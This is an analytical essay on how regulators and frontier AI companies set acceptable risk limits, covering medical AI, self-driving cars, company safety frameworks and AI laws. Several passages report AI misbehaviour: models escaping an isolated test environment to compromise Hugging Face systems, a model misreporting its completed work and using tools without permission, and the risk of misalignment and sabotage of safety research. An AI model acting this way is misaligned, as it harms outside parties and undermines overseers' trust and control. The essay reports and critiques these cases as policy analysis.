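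In January 2025, the FDA published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance on what companies should submit. The draft refers to measures such as sensitivity and specificity, and the FDA expects companies to have a strategy for detecting declines in performance after release, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

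Generative AI is harder to fit into this system because its answers are open-ended. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked how it should assess medical devices that use generative AI before and after release. The agency proposes to sort them by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the idea but warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. The FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice (RAPS's *GenAI*). Sorting devices this way could help the FDA decide where to demand better evidence, but somebody would still have to choose an error rate for each group.

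### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah lets companies test AI products under agreements that suspend some of the state's licensing rules. Doctronic signed one in October 2025, and Utah announced it in January 2026. Doctronic's AI can renew existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. A physician checks the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI may act alone, and about 10 percent of later prescriptions go to a random safety review, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

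Nolla Health's pilot, which began in October 2026, goes further because its AI issues new prescriptions. It can prescribe only from a short list of topical acne treatments. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

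The table shows the chance that these reviews would include at least one wrong prescription, assuming one decision per patient. The last column assumes a weekly sample of 20.

| True error rate | First 100 patients | First 500 patients | One year of weekly samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 65% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

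The stages can detect frequent errors but not rare, dangerous ones. By the rule of three, a system that gets 100 prescriptions right without a mistake could still have an error rate of up to 3 percent, and after 500 the rate could still be up to 0.6 percent. At an error rate of 1 percent, about four of the 400 patients in the second stage would receive a wrong prescription before a physician saw it.

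Weekly samples are slow to reveal a decline. If an update raised the error rate to 1 percent, physicians checking 20 cases a week would need about 15 weeks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing an error. If the service had 1,000 patients a week during that time, about 150 patients would receive a wrong prescription.

This may be good enough for acne creams, since the short list of treatments limits the harm a mistake can do. Doctronic's list includes drugs for which a mistake could be more serious. Its 250 checks are also spread across a whole class of drugs, so if a drug accounts for one in 50 renewals in its class, physicians will have seen only about five renewals of that drug before the AI acts alone.

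The companies proposed these safeguards. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Nolla (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026), the safety protocol is the company's own final proposal, which became binding when the state accepted it. All parties must sign any amendment. The state says the agreement relaxes its rules but does not endorse the product.

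The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the state demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem if Doctronic breaks its obligations. If the state finds the plan inadequate, the agreement lapses and the licensing division can take action against the company. Either side can also end the pilot at any time without giving a reason. These terms let Utah react quickly to unforeseen problems, but they leave the state to judge what counts as an adequate response while the pilot is running.

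Doctronic must report every month how often physicians agreed with the AI. Agreement is easy to count, but a physician who sees the AI's decision first may simply accept it. A fairer test would have physicians decide some cases before seeing the AI's recommendation. Utah does give Nolla one strong reason to be careful by barring the company from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service.

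### Self-driving cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to aim for self-driving vehicles that are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and that make roads safer overall. The phrase comes from the legal benchmark for human driving, and it sets a higher standard than average driving, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

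The difference could be large. If impaired and careless drivers cover 10 percent of all miles and cause 40 percent of crashes, everyone else crashes at two-thirds of the average rate. A car that was 20 percent safer than the average driver would then make the roads safer but still fall short of the British standard.

The transport secretary decides whether a vehicle meets the standard, guided by a statement of safety principles. The government published a draft of the statement in June 2026, in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). It plans to put the final version before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), an insurance brokers' association. The draft contains ten principles about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, but doesn't set a permitted crash rate.

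The government considered a numerical target but rejected it because British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets one, human crash rates vary between types of road, and crash statistics arrive only after the decision to authorise a vehicle. It expects vehicles that behave like careful drivers to crash as rarely as careful drivers do. This is plausible for ordinary traffic, but an automated vehicle could drive perfectly in a test and still fail in a rare situation that a person would handle easily.

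Once vehicles are authorised, the transport secretary must publish a yearly report on their performance, and regulators can investigate incidents and impose sanctions. The safety charity RoSPA warns that comparing the vehicles with human drivers as a whole can hide important differences. The draft partly addresses this by saying that vehicles should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group, so a vehicle that protected its passengers at the expense of cyclists could fail even if total injuries fell.

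American regulators have traditionally done less before release and more afterwards. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which were written mainly for cars with human drivers. The federal government can order a recall if it finds a defect, and states decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads. California suspended the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. There was no permitted crash rate, and the state based the suspension on its judgment that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented their safety.

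This approach has produced evidence that Britain lacks. Company research cited in the British consultation found that Waymo's driverless cars had 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles, through January 2025, than human drivers would have had. It also found 92 percent fewer injury crashes for pedestrians and 82 percent fewer for both cyclists and motorcyclists. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92 percent fewer claims for bodily injury, although Waymo supplied the data. These results apply to one company in the places where it operates.

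The mileage was still too small to draw a conclusion about deaths. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so a fleet would need to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is lower.

### Whether slightly better is good enough

If self-driving cars are even slightly safer than the drivers they replace, more people die each year their release is delayed. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation modelled the effects of delay and found that releasing the cars when they were 10 percent safer than the average driver would usually save more lives than waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. The British government similarly argues that a standard above "careful and competent" would delay the benefits.

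The public seems to want a higher standard. Peng Liu and colleagues surveyed 499 people in China for a 2019 study, and the answers implied that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. In an earlier British consultation, 56 percent of respondents supported the "careful and competent" standard and 39 percent opposed it, some because they wanted a higher one. Another survey cited in *Automated vehicles* found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. In government workshops, people accepted the standard more readily once they understood that it was higher than average.

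Public opinion can affect how many lives an early release saves. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year on the roads in question, and self-driving cars that are 80 percent safer will be ready in five years. Releasing cars that are 10 percent safer now would save 500 lives over those five years. If a notorious crash then delayed the better cars by another five years, 4,000 more people would die. Early release therefore saves lives on average only if the chance of such a backlash is below about one in eight. A regulator could demand more than a slight improvement even if it cared only about the number of deaths.

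### What a general-purpose model lacks

These regulators could limit the harm from a failure by limiting the task. IDx-DR works with one model of camera and only for adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. Nolla's AI can prescribe only from a list, so it cannot prescribe a dangerous drug if the list contains none. Britain can authorise a car for particular places. Nobody can write a list of permitted tasks for a general-purpose model without turning it into a narrower product.

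The regulators also had a human baseline, whether or not they used it as a limit, because researchers can measure the error rates of ophthalmologists, physicians and drivers. A general-purpose model does thousands of jobs, each with its own baseline, and no professional's error rate can serve as a baseline for how often a model helps someone build a weapon.

A chatbot's errors are also harder to count, because harm from its bad advice may go unreported. By contrast, a reading centre can grade every photograph in a trial, and a serious crash usually leaves a police report or an insurance claim.

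A regulator could still set limits for particular uses of a general-purpose model, such as answering questions about doses in the medicines example. But results from one setting may not apply in another, even for a narrow tool. In *Deployment-Specific Benefit and Harm in Clinical Artificial Intelligence*, Mikkelsen (2026) studied a technical adjustment to systems that search medical text. The adjustment improved six of the 13 configurations tested and made the other seven worse, and published descriptions of the systems were not enough to predict which would benefit.

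Developers may also be able to avoid such limits by selling the model for general use. The FDA regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, which depends largely on the software's intended use. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that developers can find it hard to tell whether their software qualifies. Two products built on the same model could give the same wrong dose, and only the one sold as a medical device might have had to meet a performance goal.

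## How frontier AI companies set their own limits

No regulator sets an error rate for a general-purpose chatbot, so the companies that build the most capable models decide for themselves when one is safe enough. In May 2024, the UK government announced that 16 companies had agreed, at a summit it co-hosted in Seoul, to publish safety frameworks explaining how they decide. Each company would state when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless reduced. If it could not keep a risk below that threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies also agreed to take advice on the thresholds from trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate".

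*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, counted twelve developers with published policies. Some laws now require such documents. But under the commitments made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, each company picks its own thresholds, gathers the evidence and judges whether its model is below them.

### What the frameworks limit

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all rely on capability thresholds, and none of them states an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

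The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The developer should then make "a strong argument" that such people will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't say how large an increase would be significant.

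Anthropic is more precise about capability. A model crosses its threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the rate of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, if developers would normally increase effective training scale ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold increase in the same period.

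OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This definition specifies the severity of a failure but not its acceptable probability. OpenAI requires its safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly identifies capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards.

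OpenAI and Anthropic use fixed baselines for some thresholds to guard against drift. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with biological weapons to the help that tools available in 2021 could give. The baseline for Anthropic's novel weapons threshold is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

Neither company now sets a numerical safety margin. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold buffer between its current models and a capability threshold, but the company dropped it in October 2024 because evaluation science was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. That is a reasonable objection to the specific figure, but poor measurement is usually a reason for a larger buffer.

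In practice, OpenAI sometimes takes precautions before it is certain that a model has reached a risk threshold. On 7 August 2026, it determined that its unreleased Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities and tightened its monitoring. More than three weeks later, it concluded that Astra did meet the critical threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

### Who decides, and who can change the rules

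The table compares how the three companies make decisions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of its policy, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body that helps choose the company's directors.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior leaders, with advice from an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
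| Who can overrule them | The board and the trust must approve a decision that relies heavily on marginal risk | The board | Nobody outside Google |
| Who changes the rules | The board, after consulting the trust | Senior leaders, with advice from the safety group | The company |
| Role of rivals | The company promises to delay a model only in certain competitive situations | The company may relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model | The framework referred to rivals as of October 2025 |

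People inside each company make every decision in the table, although Anthropic's trust is more independent than the other decision-makers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the company's new governance section "thin" and finds limited external accountability.

Anthropic made the largest change to its rules in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic replaced that commitment with recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers pause and others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, but adds that this has not yet happened.

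Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no rival will soon develop such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. If a careless rival is close behind, Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause but has not promised one. The pressure to release a dangerous model would probably be greatest in that situation.

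Anthropic has also tightened some rules. It must now publish regular reports on the total risk from its models and acknowledge when that risk is significant, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to demand an outside review of these reports, and it must approve the reviewers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organisation GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments the company would not keep. But GovAI worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

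Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company's 2025 revision of the framework removed mass manipulation and disinformation from its critical risks. OpenAI also began publishing reports on how well its safeguards work, according to The Decoder.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved in opposite directions on protecting models from theft by insiders. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by one of its security standards, arguing that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. In April 2026, Google DeepMind raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insider threats. Each choice may suit the company's estimate of the danger, but outsiders cannot check that without a stated limit on acceptable risk.

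### How outside researchers rated the frameworks

In December 2025, researchers from SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

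All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The researchers argue that a company without a stated tolerance still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders then struggle to notice if the company becomes more lenient.

The criteria follow the framework by Campos and colleagues, under which developers should consult the public or seek guidance from regulators when deciding how much risk to accept. Anthropic's current procedure for its risk reports includes neither step. Anthropic's experts draft the report, colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders comment, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The procedure probably does not break the promise the companies made in Seoul, because they agreed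 to take input from governments only "as appropriate".

The ratings measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. They also depend on the raters' view of good risk management, and some of the raters helped write the framework behind the criteria. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their rules. But the raters' preferences are unlikely to explain the low scores on risk tolerance, since outsiders can confirm that the current frameworks still state no acceptable failure probability.

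### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had already paused some of its training because of its framework in the summer of 2026. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI separately found the first evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold, at which its framework committed it to pausing development. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

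OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September with stronger safeguards. The threshold therefore forced the company to stop and improve its safeguards, but the company itself decided when they were good enough.

OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. The new model was better at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the release because of concerns its researchers raised during internal tests.

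Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points, Jain said in a statement quoted in *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026).

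Jain described the standard in words, not numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how far short the model fell. A rise in dishonest reports would count as a regression whether it was from 1 in 1,000 tasks to 2 in 1,000 or from 5 percent to 10 percent. Outsiders can learn little about the total risk from the comparison with GPT-6 Astra, since the older model may also have misled users too often.

The decision also fell outside the three risk areas in OpenAI's public framework, because misleading a user about a completed task is not a biological, cyber or self-improvement capability. This is evidence that OpenAI applies standards it does not publish. Nobody outside the company could have predicted the decision from the framework or, if OpenAI had released the model, known that it had broken a rule.

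The cancellation did limited harm to OpenAI, which had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market by mid-November, about a month after the planned release. On the day of the cancellation, the company also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document their safety arguments before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. The paper treats full safety cases as a long-term aim, because AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

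### Anthropic's "low" risk and METR's review

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It does not need a new report for each release, but a significantly more capable public model requires its own analysis. In its report on risks as of July 2026, the company judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by sabotaging safety research inside the company.

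Anthropic gave METR access to material withheld from the public version of its Risk Report. METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in October. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well.

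METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If a model has a 20 percent chance of being high-risk, and an assessment rates 95 percent of low-risk models and 60 percent of high-risk models as "low", then a "low" rating still leaves about a 14 percent chance that the model is high-risk (0.12 / (0.12 + 0.76)). If the assessment missed only 5 percent of high-risk models, that chance would be about 1 percent.

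METR's agreement may also not last. If limited ability is the main protection, the argument weakens with each more capable model, and Anthropic will have to rely more on safeguards that METR found less convincing. After seeing the withheld examples, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version therefore left out information that made the company look less safe, though Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold it.

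The word "low" does not specify an amount of risk. It could describe a yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Anthropic and METR could both call a risk "low" even if their estimates differed by a factor of 100, and neither would have to say whether the risk was acceptable.

Deployment did not depend on the outside review. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report before sending it to the board. Outside reviewers may receive it up to a week later and then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes future reviews will be finished before the board considers a report. It currently requires an outside review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report omits important information.

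If Anthropic had to prove to a regulator that the risk was below a limit, it would probably fail, because METR's findings would count as inconclusive. Under its own policy, Anthropic's leaders can weigh the same evidence and decide to continue.

### A proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Both said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

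Shared limits address the problem that led Anthropic to withdraw its promise, because a careful developer would no longer fall behind by waiting. They would still need a measure that every company could apply. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, its perplexity is

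(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the companies could agree on a score that no model may go below without proof of adequate safeguards. Calculating perplexity takes little compute and does not require anyone to guess what terrorists will do.

Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example, a company could train a model to be better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

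Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can improve a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. This objection is especially awkward for OpenAI, which had paused reinforcement learning in August for safety reasons.

Even with a better measure, someone would have to decide where each limit lies, what evidence shows that safeguards are adequate, and what happens to a company that ignores the agreement. If the developers decide this together, rivalry will influence the limits less, but people outside the industry will have no more say than they do now.

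### The case for company-set limits and the case against

The companies' best argument for setting their own limits is that they have access to their models before anyone else. OpenAI found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra in internal tests, when no customer or regulator could have used the model. But a company can share this access. METR became more critical of Anthropic's monitoring once it saw the withheld examples. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that METR and three other organisations would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. Access is therefore a better reason for companies to supply the evidence than for them to judge it.

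Technical knowledge is harder to share. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026, and admits the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A regulator with less experience of the technology might have written a worse definition and kept it for years.

Companies can also act quickly. If OpenAI's monitoring raises a top-priority alert, its staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The FDA, by comparison, took 19 months to issue its heart-risk rule for diabetes drugs. However, companies can loosen their limits just as quickly. Anthropic replaced its central promise without needing permission from anyone outside its governance structure.

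The first argument against letting AI companies set their own limits is that a company has a financial reason to choose a lenient limit if it pays for all of its precautions but bears only part of the harm. OpenAI reports that its monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and that its new security measures caused "great cost and delays" to research.

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can put safety ahead of an early release. But customers would also dislike an agent that misreports its work and uses tools without permission, so OpenAI's commercial interests partly matched the public's. A company would face a harder test with a model that customers love but that slightly raises the risk of a pandemic.

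Rivalry has already affected the written rules, since fear of being overtaken by less careful developers led Anthropic to withdraw its promise.

The Hugging Face incident is the clearest example of a company imposing risk on others. OpenAI chose how to isolate its models during the tests, and another company's systems were harmed when the isolation failed. The harm occurred before any release, so even a strict limit on released models would not have prevented it.

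Both companies accept that outsiders should have a larger role. Anthropic writes that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, calls for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before release.

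## What frontier AI laws require and what governments propose

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models. These laws require companies to do some of what they had promised voluntarily, such as having a safety framework and reporting serious incidents. But they let each company decide what probability of catastrophe is acceptable. In November 2026, California's government and a committee of British MPs both proposed that public authorities take over more of that decision.

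### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, but the Act does not state how much risk may remain. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes it as the default way to demonstrate compliance. Developers that don't sign the code must demonstrate compliance by other means.

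Under the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable in four steps:

1. For each major risk, it defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached.
2. It explains why a model in the tiers it accepts would pose an acceptable risk.
3. It applies the tiers with a "safety margin" that allows for errors and later changes.
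4. It goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to withhold or restrict the model, or add safeguards and assess it again.

This safety margin is a buffer below a limit, unlike the margin in a non-inferiority test. It must allow for abilities the model may gain after the assessment, abilities the testers failed to draw out, and safeguards that users may get around.

Suppose a developer decides that a model becomes too dangerous when it can solve 50 percent of the problems in a test of laboratory skills. Its testers may have missed 10 points of the model's ability, and better tools could add 5 points after release. To allow for both, the developer would set a safety margin of 15 points and accept only a model that scores below 35 percent. A second developer could follow the same four steps, set the tier at 70 percent with a margin of 5 points, and release a model that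 scores 60 percent.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can challenge a lax choice. Developers that sign the code must send the office their framework and, for each model, a report justifying its release. In most cases they must also let independent evaluators test the model.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

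A developer must justify a release in writing but does not need permission. To impose a fine afterwards, the Commission must show that the developer broke the Act deliberately or negligently. It would probably have to argue that a tier or safety margin was not "appropriate", the word the code uses, without a figure of its own for comparison. The AI Office could strengthen its position by publishing the ranges it considers appropriate, much as the FAA put its one-in-a-billion figure in guidance rather than in the regulation.

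### Three state laws without a limit

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework that includes its thresholds for identifying catastrophic capabilities. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The legislature defined the failure and its minimum severity but set no limit on its probability.

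California checks companies mostly through the companies' own reports. Under the California Legislature's text, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly (2025).

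The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes. Its maximum fine under the EU Act would be $600 million.

Punishing companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to keep those frameworks vague. If a company promises to keep the yearly risk below 1 in 10,000, it is in breach if it carries on after its estimate rises to 1 in 5,000. A breach is much harder to prove when the company has promised only to keep risk "acceptable". A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

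New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its framework can find out whether the company followed the framework, but not whether the framework was strict enough.

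None of the three laws sets a maximum probability of catastrophe or bans the release of a model that is too risky. California and New York both considered such a ban and dropped it.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers, before training a model, to be able to shut it down completely. It would also have forbidden them to release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling mass casualties or comparable harm. Early versions required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, but the final version required only "reasonable care", which is easier for a developer to show. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

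SB 53, which the same state senator introduced the following year, did not bar the release of any model. One draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited any release creating an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's.

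Neither abandoned clause contained a number, so courts would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant, perhaps only after a disaster. But a prosecutor could have used the clauses to argue that a company's limit was too lenient. Under the laws that passed, a company can set a lenient limit and still comply, as long as it describes the limit honestly and keeps to it.

### The federal order on cyber capabilities

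No federal law limits the risk from a frontier model. The most specific federal measure is Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, which sets up a voluntary scheme for models with advanced cyber capabilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security agencies build a classified benchmark, and a model that reaches the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks a participating developer for up to 30 days' access before it gives the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

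The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the process can catch mistakes, and suggests that government-funded research centres act as independent assessors. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, so they would have no financial stake in the result.

Keeping the threshold secret may make it harder for developers to train a model to score just below it, but it also prevents the public from judging whether the threshold is sensible. The threshold triggers an inspection but does not prohibit a release, so the order leaves the final decision with the developer.

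The table compares the instruments now on the books.

| | Who picks the limit | Who checks | Who bears the burden of proof | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | The developer, but the AI Office can challenge it | The developer, outside evaluators and the AI Office | The developer must justify release; the Commission must prove a breach | Restriction or recall of the model; fines of up to 3% of turnover |
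| California's SB 53 | The developer | State agencies, mainly from company reports | The state must prove a breach | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | A new state office | The state must prove a breach | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | Independent auditors from 2028 | The state must prove a breach | Civil penalties |
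| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA, for cyber capabilities only | The NSA | Nobody, because the threshold does not block release | Nothing, because the scheme is voluntary |

### California's plan for state standards

Newsom changed course in September 2026, two years after his veto, and told state agencies to draw up safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that tried to defeat companies' security protocols.

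The agencies published their recommendations on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards for all AI developers. Independent bodies would test and verify models during training, development and deployment. Companies would need a verified way to shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

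The plan would change the answer to all four questions in the table. The state would set the standard, independent verifiers would check it, developers would have to pass the check, and a dangerous model could lose its permission to operate. However, the announcement gives no acceptable probability, and the "baseline standard" could be a list of required tests with no limit on risk. Most of the plan also needs new legislation. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would decide whether to sign it.

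California's SB 813, which Newsom signed in September, could supply the verifiers because it creates a framework for independent verification organisations. In the version that a California State Assembly analysis described before the bill's final passage, a state commission would write minimum standards for whether a model meets California's legal requirements and advanced standards for whether it goes substantially further. Ordinary auditors could check models against the minimum standards, but only the independent verification organisations could assess them against the advanced ones.

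Since SB 53 sets no maximum risk, a verifier would have no limit to enforce, and a model could satisfy the minimum standards whatever its probability of causing a catastrophe. The advanced standards would reflect "emerging best practices", and if those practices come from the leading companies, the companies will again have set the limit. The November plan could solve this problem if the state's baseline included a limit for verifiers to apply.

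California would also have to stop companies from shopping for a lenient verifier. Suppose each verifier has a 20 percent chance of passing a model that is too dangerous. If their mistakes are independent, a company that tries three verifiers has a 49 percent chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.8^3). The state could prevent this by assigning the verifier or by requiring companies to disclose every assessment they start. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

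### Britain's missing thresholds

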